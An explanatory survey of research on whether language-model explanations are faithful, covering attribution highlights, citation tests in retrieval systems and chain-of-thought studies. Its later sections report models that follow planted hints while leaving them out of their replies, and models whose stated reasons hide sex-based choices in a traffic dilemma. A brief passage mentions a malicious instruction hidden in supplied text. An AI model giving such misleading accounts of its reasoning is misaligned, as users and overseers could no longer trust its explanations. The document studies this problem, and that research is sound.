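A person can usually ignore a typing error, but the error can change the tokens a model receives. The word "explains" may be a single token, while "expkains" breaks into unusual fragments. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one letter in every tenth word of four sets of reasoning questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. In smaller models, adding fillers such as "um" did almost no harm, so the extra length of the split words was not the problem.

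Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. In a related test that swapped neighbouring characters in maths problems, smaller models lost 77% of the answers they had previously got right when the swap affected a number, and 33% otherwise. Typing 84 instead of 48 changes the question, and a reader couldn't be expected to notice the mistake.

Punctuation and layout can also affect accuracy. Sadrieh cites an earlier study in which formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters produced accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. In Sadrieh's own tests of four models, the best phrasing varied from question to question, so a user can't learn one phrasing that is safe for every question. This interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual questions.

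Strong models are much less sensitive to prompt wording on some tasks. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three very different prompts. One was a bare question, one described an expert and a method, and one demanded a single letter. The five leading models scored about 97% to 99% under all three. This is good evidence that prompt sensitivity has shrunk for questions with one right answer. It is weaker evidence for requests such as the washing-machine question, where several answers are reasonable and a change of wording could change which one the model gives.

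A user who repeats a question in the same words and gets the same answer may wrongly conclude that the wording didn't matter. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used two similar prompts to ask models to pick 20 genes from the same data. For some models, the two lists had little in common, even when each prompt gave very stable results over repeated runs.

### Internal units with several meanings

Developers can also look inside the model, but its individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several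 concepts. Knowing that a neuron was active is therefore no more informative than knowing a recommender's latent factor.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate this mixture into features with clearer meanings, but these features can also be mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a feature in the older model GPT-2 that responds to 232 words with multiple senses, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". The paper also suggests that standard measures exaggerate the problem. Among words with several senses, about 57% of the input pairs that activated an apparently mixed neuron shared only a spelling, like "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank".

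Developers also cannot rely on a part of the model to keep the same function. Attention consists of many units called heads, and researchers had identified some that favour the prompt and others that favour knowledge from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work in which these heads switched roles after a slight change in how strongly the two sources conflicted. Watching a particular head therefore may not reveal whether the date of the bridge came from the prompt or from training.

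### Reasons in the same prose as the answer

A chatbot's explanation is easier to mistake for a person's thoughts than the old classifier's list of weights. When the user asks the chatbot why it recommended a repair, it may reply, "Because a repair usually costs much less than a new machine." A technician who said this would probably be reporting something she had considered. The chatbot's sentence comes from the same token-by-token process as its advice. If the first token sampled for that advice had been "Replace", the chatbot could have given an equally fluent reason about energy bills.

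Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language system asked to explain an earlier answer has no access to information about how it produced that answer, but that explanations in ordinary language still give a strong impression of transparency. Experiments are needed to determine how often such explanations are accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which asking for an explanation changed how accurately models answered, so advice given with reasons may differ from the advice the user would have received without them.

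Some chatbots also show the reasoning they wrote before answering, but users may see only an edited version. Ku found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries of this text, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking returned it in full. A summary can omit a step that affected the answer, and users can't compare it with the original.

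## Can highlighting words show why a language system gave its answer?

Users can't follow a language model's calculations, but they can see the text they gave it and often the pages it retrieved. Many explanations therefore highlight that text, with a stronger colour for the parts that mattered more to the answer. These highlights are feature attributions whose inputs are words, and developers can compute the scores behind them in several ways, including with LIME and Shapley values.

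### Deleting words

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Suppose a sentiment system gives these scores, where a positive number means a favourable review:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| No words | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| bad | −0.8 |
| not bad | +0.4 |

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.8, so "not" gets 1.2. Deleting "bad" instead lowers it to −0.2, so "bad" gets 0.6. These add up to 1.8, although the two words together raised the score by only 0.4, because their joint effect is counted in both values.

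Shapley values avoid the double counting by averaging each word's effect over both orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.2 if it comes first and by 1.2 if it comes after "bad", which averages to 0.5. "Bad" changes it by −0.8 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes after "not", which averages to −0.1. These shares add up to the full score of 0.4, but a reader would see one clearly favourable word and one slightly unfavourable one. A system that always added 0.5 for "not" and subtracted 0.1 for "bad" would produce the same highlight, even though it would score "bad" on its own at −0.1, while this system scores it at −0.8.

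The missing part is the interaction between the words. Separately, they score −0.2 and −0.8, so the pair would score −1.0 if neither word affected the other. Together they score 0.4, so the interaction adds 1.4, and the Shapley calculation gives each word half of that. Sun describes highlights that score pairs of words or phrases, which could show the 1.4 directly. These highlights suit a two-word review better than a long message, which has too many pairs to display.

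### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so developers can also calculate how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient. One calculation gives the gradient for every word, whereas the deletion method requires running the network again for each word.

Gradients can miss important words when the output has stopped rising. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Similarly, a review might contain so much praise that a slight change to "superb" doesn't affect the output.

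Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline and moves in a straight line to the real input, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. For text, the suggested baseline replaces the numbers that represent each word with zeros. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calculations and adds up the results for all of a word's numbers.

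Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, but the two methods can divide it differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one everywhere along the line. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

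They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of conditions that only this method meets. But such proofs can't show that the conditions fit what a user wants to know.

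### The dispute over attention

Attention weights looked like ready-made highlights, since the model computes them anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea mainly on recurrent networks, which were then common. They reported three findings:

- **Attention agreed only weakly with other measures.** On film reviews, its rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 means the same order. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other.
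- **Shuffling the weights often changed little.** The researchers reassigned the weights to random words, and many predictions stayed almost the same.
- **Very different weights could give the same output.** In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". The researchers found others that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from different words before it applies attention. By then, the numbers at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review. In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. Attention also behaved more as people would expect when a few words determined the answer, as in the medical records of patients with diabetes.

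Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one output score, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own, scored with F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

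| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the model with equal weights for all words | Scores hardly fell on two news tasks, so attention had little to explain there; on diabetes records they fell from 0.775 to 0.706 |
| Retrain from different random starting points | On some tasks, attention varied a lot without anyone trying to change it |
| Give the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation | On film reviews, the original weights scored 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and deliberately different weights 0.700 |
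| Train a whole model to keep the predictions but change the attention | This worked, but the weights usually could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's test |

The third test is good evidence that attention weights contain some real information about which words matter. The fourth partly supports Jain and Wallace because it produced working models that made similar predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this should worry anyone who wants attention weights to give a single faithful explanation, though the weights may still give plausible ones.

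The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Attention contains information about important words, but a word's weight doesn't measure its effect on the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later attempts to fix this, such as forcing attention onto fewer words or accounting for the size of the numbers that the weights multiply. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work that found attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

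*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a more recent method, AT2, which learns how to combine the weights from a model's many attention heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. It performed about as well as methods that require much more computation. This seems the best resolution so far, because it uses attention as evidence of a word's effect without assuming that the two are the same.

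### Selecting a passage first

Developers can also build the highlight into the system. One model selects a passage, and another sees only that passage and gives the answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls such systems inherently faithful because the highlight shows which text the answering model used. *ERASER* is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each correct answer.

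The restriction can reduce accuracy. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the two models separately, the system scored 0.877 at checking claims against evidence, compared with 0.870 for a model that read everything. On film reviews it scored 0.860, compared with 0.970. This may be partly because a sentence or two can settle a factual claim, while a reviewer's opinion is often spread over the whole text.

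The guarantee also requires the two models to be independent, as DeYoung and colleagues note in a footnote. If developers train them together, the selecting model could learn to encode its own verdict in its selections, for example by selecting a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The answering model would have used the punctuation, but the highlight wouldn't show the reasons for the verdict. Even without such a code, the highlight doesn't show why the selecting model chose a passage or how the answering model interpreted it.

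### Two tests of a highlight

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of faithfulness that researchers can apply to any highlight:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the highlighted part, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability that a review is positive and highlights "a superb cast". The probability falls to 40% without those words and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

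A highlight can do well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. If the review also praises "a brilliant script", removing the highlighted words about the cast might lower the probability only to 88%. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, while sufficiency would still be 0.05. The highlighted words would be enough for the verdict, but the praise for the script would also support it.

For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the measures over highlights of different lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. These are the results for film reviews:

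| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

On these reviews, attention was the most plausible method because it agreed best with people's own choice of words. It was not the most faithful, since removing the words it favoured had less effect than removing those chosen by gradients or LIME. LIME did well on both faithfulness measures, though it had an advantage because, like the measures, it works by removing words.

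### Does deletion measure importance or damage?

Both tests run the model on text with words missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection to similar tests on images. They could not find an experiment that separated the effects of strange inputs from faults in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical conditions.

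Some of DeYoung and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for this reason. On one reading-comprehension task, the model was on average more confident in its answer when given only the words LIME had highlighted than when given the full text. The rest of the text may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may be overconfident when given only fragments.

Researchers can make the damaged text familiar to a model by deleting the highlighted words from the training data too, training a new model on what remains and measuring how much worse it performs. DeYoung and colleagues mention this method, known as ROAR, but reuse the existing model. Retraining takes far more computation, and the new model may learn to rely on words that the original ignored. The test then measures how much information the deleted words contained rather than how much the original model used them.

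Comparing a highlight with random deletions takes less computation. On the film reviews, removing random words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so damage to the text alone probably can't explain LIME's 0.187. The comparison is imperfect because removing "not" can damage a sentence more than removing "the". Researchers can also remove whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text.

Integrated gradients have the same problem. The method uses points between a list of zeros and the real words that don't correspond to any text, which makes them unlike the model's training data too.

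### What the impossibility results prove

Mathematical conditions don't guarantee a useful highlight either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that meet two conditions, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Second, if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect.

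An invented example shows the difficulty. Two systems score the enthusiasm of a review by counting its exclamation marks.

| Exclamation marks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When a review has two marks and the baseline has none, the marks get a score of 1 in both systems. But a third mark would raise System A's output and lower System B's. A person who saw only the highlight could not tell which would happen.

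Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any attribution score and any behaviour near the actual input, there is a possible model that has both. Someone who relies on the score alone therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output, or whether changing it would have any effect. For example, an input with a score of zero may still affect the output.

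The theorem covers what users can safely conclude from a highlight when they know nothing else about the model. It doesn't prove that every highlight is wrong, and the conclusion is different for simple models such as the bank's linear formula. It also doesn't apply to all methods. Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients do reveal the effect of a sufficiently small change. They also tested neural networks on tables and images, though not on text, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at these questions.

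They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For example, a user who wonders what would happen without "not" can enter "bad" and get −0.8. She could not have worked this out from the Shapley share of 0.5.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of inputs is correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different correlated inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

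### Which sentence in the prompt led to the answer?

With a chatbot, the text to highlight may be a long article and the output a paragraph. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt the idea behind LIME to this situation. Their method traces a statement in the answer to sentences in the supplied text:

1. Choose a random half or so of the sentences and remove the rest.
2. Calculate how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what remains.
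3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the likelihood from which sentences are present, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
5. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

Random selections can detect causes that one-at-a-time deletion misses. Suppose two sentences in an article both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The chatbot has a 90% chance of writing "1932" if it is given either or both sentences, and a 20% chance if it is given neither. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the chance, so each would score zero. But a random selection leaves out both about a quarter of the time. Averaged over the four combinations, the chance is 90% when the first sentence is present and 55% when it is absent, so the first sentence scores 35 points, as does the second.

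A linear model with these weights would predict a 107.5% chance when both sentences are present. *ContextCite* therefore fits its linear model to the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, and converts the result back to a probability.

In tests on two small language models, *ContextCite* with just 32 random selections matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, one-at-a-time deletion and similarity of meaning. Averaged attention weights did nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, *ContextCite* ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

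The method needs dozens of extra calculations for each statement, as well as the model's probabilities, which users of a chat service generally can't see. In practice, the provider would have to produce the highlights. They would also cover only the text given to the chatbot. If the date came from the chatbot's training instead, removing sentences would have little effect, so all the scores should be near zero.

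### Do citations support a claim, or did they cause it?

Although the links in an AI search answer look like highlights of this kind, they usually aren't computed by removing sources to see how the answer changes. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes systems that write citations together with the answer from those that write the answer first and then look for sources. A source can have caused the answer only if the system had it before writing, and even then it may not have.

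Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to make it. For the answer "The bridge opened in 1932", there are four possibilities:

| What the linked page gives as the opening date | The page led to the answer | The answer came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | The link supports and explains the answer | The link supports the answer but doesn't explain it |
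| 1933, after building work ended in 1932 | The model misread the page | The link neither supports nor explains the answer |

A user can check the date by reading the page, whichever column applies. But to find out why the chatbot gave a wrong date, she needs to know which column applies, and she can't learn that from the page.

Researchers can test whether a citation is based on a source's content by planting words in another source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes an early version of this test. The researchers took a statement from the answer of a large model trained to cite its sources and added it to random documents. The model then cited those documents for the statement in 12% of cases.

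In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models. In one example, a model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cites an article about him. The researchers then copy four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gives the same answer but now cites the episode, although the Ledger article is still available.

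Such planted words moved the citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The model had not cited the altered passage for any of these claims before the words were added.

This is good evidence that matching words can outweigh a passage's content. It doesn't mean that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful, because ordinary pages contain no planted phrases. The altered passage also slightly supports the claim, since it now names the actor. But a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful. When Abbas and colleagues put false facts into retrieved passages for *Cited but Unused*, models often cited a passage even though their answer came from training.

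Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were about as easy to move as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The study could detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan used models with 7 billion parameters and supplied the passages themselves, so the rates for commercial AI search services could be quite different.

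Work on a model's internal calculations suggests why citations can be unreliable. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal numbers from one run into the other to see which ones affected whether the model added a citation.

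The numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. They seem to record whether the name also appears in the document. The numbers at the answer were not among those with the strongest effect. When van Dort and Heuss amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promoted citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and the accuracy of its answers hardly changed.

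## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Highlights and citations require extra software, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of its reasons. The user with the ten-year-old washing machine could ask for one after the chatbot has advised a repair, or the model could write one before giving its advice. Researchers call the second kind a chain of thought.

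If the model gives a reason after writing the word "Repair", that written reason can't have led to the word. It may still be accurate if whatever led to the advice also shapes the explanation. A chain of thought written before the advice can influence it, as any earlier tokens can. But so can other parts of the conversation, such as the user's remark that her husband would rather keep the old machine, and the chain of thought may leave them out.

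*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning from whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test for dependence by deleting part of a chain of thought, or inserting a mistake into it, and checking whether the answer changes. A chain of thought about repair costs could pass this test even if it left out the husband's influence on the answer.

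### Learning to explain from people

Early systems learned to explain their answers by imitating explanations that people had written. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes e-SNLI, a collection of such explanations that Camburu and colleagues released in 2018. Each entry has a pair of sentences, a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and a person's reason for the correct label. One pair of this type is "A fisherman using a cellphone on a boat" and "A fisherman is sleeping on his boat". The label is "contradiction", and a person might write that nobody can use a phone while asleep.

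A model that has learned to write reasons for its answers might still choose "contradiction" only because the word "sleeping" often appeared in contradictory sentence pairs during training.

Models can even write reasons for answers they didn't give. For their experiments, Dhaini and colleagues had models explain the correct answers to questions those same models had got wrong.

### Tests with a planted hint

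The best-known tests of self-explanations add a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is (A)", an example from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025). If a model switches its answer from B to A when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought often left such hints out. Models trained for extended reasoning seemed to mention hints more often than other models, but they also omitted some.

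More recent tests examine a model's reasoning text separately from its final reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young then searched both the reasoning text and the reply for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint comes up | Share of cases |
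|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In the reasoning and the reply | about 32% |
| Only in the reply | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies.

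These results are a strong reason to show users the reasoning, which some chatbots return only as a summary. But they may overstate how fully the reasoning discloses a hint's influence, because a keyword search like Young's can't distinguish "the hint suggests A, so I'll go with A" from a passage that mentions the hint and then argues for A on other grounds.

Newer models are harder to test this way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly resist planted hints. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so the test can't measure how faithfully it explains its ordinary decisions. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no workable test designed for the faithfulness of reasoning.

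### Predicting the answer to a similar case

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require tricking the model. If an explanation reveals what a model bases its decisions on, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. Researchers call this predictability simulatability. The test has five steps:

1. A model reads a description of a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
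2. The researchers choose a similar case, usually a real record that differs in one or two facts.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and guesses how the original model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
5. The original model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both guesses.

The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

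gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. They have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 0.30. If accuracy had started at 60%, the same gain would give a score of 0.15, because 40 points were available. A score of 1 means explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

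Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who might resign, incomes, a bank's marketing campaign and traffic dilemmas. Five AI models served as predictors. These are the average results for five of the models tested:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Cases where every predictor was wrong despite the explanation |
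|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 0.11 to 0.37. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, scored highest. Letting models reason longer before answering also made little difference.

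The researchers also compared explanations in the reply with chains of thought, using the Qwen models, whose full reasoning they could read. The explanations in the reply helped predictors more. They averaged 135 words, while the chains averaged 722, so the relevant facts were probably easier to find. This is compatible with Young's finding that replies omit hints, because a reply can list the medical facts that mattered and still leave out an improper influence.

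### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

Explanations might help predictors even if they contain no self-knowledge. Predictors tended to overestimate how often the original model's answer would change. When it stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Any text that made the first answer sound well founded might have produced some of this improvement.

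Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with that of another model, from a different family, that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. In the similar case, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer to the similar case when given its own explanation, but not when given the other model's.

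Over all the cases, the difference was much smaller.

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

In every model family, self-explanations produced a larger gain than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones, and the differences were statistically significant. But the outside models' explanations produced about nine tenths of that gain, so most of the benefit came from content that another capable model could write after seeing only the case and the answer.

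Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Some of the advantage might come from models reading their own reasoning text, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage. A more modest interpretation is that a model that tends to give weight to length of service may do so both when it decides and when it explains, without any record of how it decided. Its explanation would then be informative because the same tendency shaped both the decision and the explanation.

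### Explanations that misled every predictor

After reading the explanation, all five predictors guessed wrong in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though some of the predictors might also have been wrong without them.

The clearest example is a traffic dilemma. A self-driving car can continue into a barrier and kill its passengers, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. They explained that a car should not actively steer into people, even people who are breaking the law.

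The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The stated principle still required the car to continue, but both models chose to have it swerve. In both versions, the models' choices killed the men and spared the women. Neither explanation would have led a reader to expect this.

An omission can be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive and also discussed her education, age and sex, but not her race or marital status. Yet it changed its answer for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Since both facts changed at once, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

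Such cases don't establish that models systematically hide social bias. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer questions, they were 83% more common when the patient's history of radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task.

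Chance explains only part of the problem. A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored 0.78 for one and 0.91 for the other. The actual scores were 0.36 and 0.35.

The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the traffic dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse. A user who finds a chatbot's explanation of a medical risk informative therefore can't assume that its explanation of a moral choice is informative too.

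The test is also more structured than a conversation. Its main results come from questions with two possible answers, and the prompts asked each model to list the most important factors. Mayne and colleagues write that extending the measure to free text, such as a page of advice about a washing machine, is an open problem. The predictors were AI models, so the scores don't show how much a person would learn from the same explanations.

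### Should explanations be useful instead?

In their opinion paper of July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests, and object to each:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** A single language model can give different answers and different explanations when someone repeats a prompt, so one run is weak evidence.
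- **A model that decides similarly on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.** A missing comma can change a language model's answer, so two prompts that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model.
- **Each part of the input contributes independently.** Tests based on this idea delete words and watch the answer, but a model may fall back on what it learned in training.

They add that artificially written test cases may contain patterns a model can exploit. The tests also don't measure the same thing. Dhaini and colleagues found that two measures of faithfulness can differ substantially in which explanations they rate as most faithful.

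These objections are strong against tests that insert or delete single words, but weaker against Mayne and colleagues' test, which uses mostly real records, deletes nothing, and estimates the effect of random variation. Three differently worded prompts gave similar gains for one model, between 0.26 and 0.30. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study but set simulatability aside because they regard it as based on faithfulness and plausibility.

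Both papers hold that self-explanations are flawed but worth keeping, though they disagree about what a self-explanation is. Mayne and colleagues treat it as evidence of how the model decides, including some information that only the model has. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can examine its own decision, and propose treating the explanation as an argument for a person to assess. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They suggest judging such explanations by whether they help people decide more accurately, faster or with fewer harmful mistakes.

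Which view is more useful depends on the reader. A doctor can check the patient's file to see whether a blood test supports a diagnosis, so the model's argument is useful even if the test played no part in its answer. A refused loan applicant needs to know what led to the refusal, so a reason that played no part in it doesn't help her.

Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their claim therefore fits the applicant better than the doctor, though the doctor is also at risk because a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

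### Training models to give faithful reasons

Nobody knows in advance what led a particular model to its answer, so developers can't simply collect faithful explanations and train the model to copy them. Doi and colleagues first tested the model with software that hid one word at a time, much like the deletion method for highlights, to find the word that most affected the answer. For "I hate waking up early", which a model labels negative, that word might be "hate". The researchers then trained the model to name the word when asked which one had mattered most. They trained separate versions to blank the word out, or to replace it so that the label would flip.

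An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's answer. These are the results for the larger of two models, with 13 billion parameters, on the sentiment of short social media posts:

| What the model had to do | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
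| Change a word to flip the verdict | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The low scores for naming a word should be judged against a low maximum. Even the words that the software found by testing changed this model's answer only about 30% of the time, probably because many posts contain several words that support the same answer. Training didn't always help. On pairs of sentences like the one about the fisherman, the same model's success rate at flipping its own verdict fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

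Training models to name words carried over modestly to other tasks. A model trained this way on sentiment improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Training them to blank out and replace words carried over poorly. However, models that had learned one form of explanation often improved at the others, which suggests that they had learned more than a fixed format.

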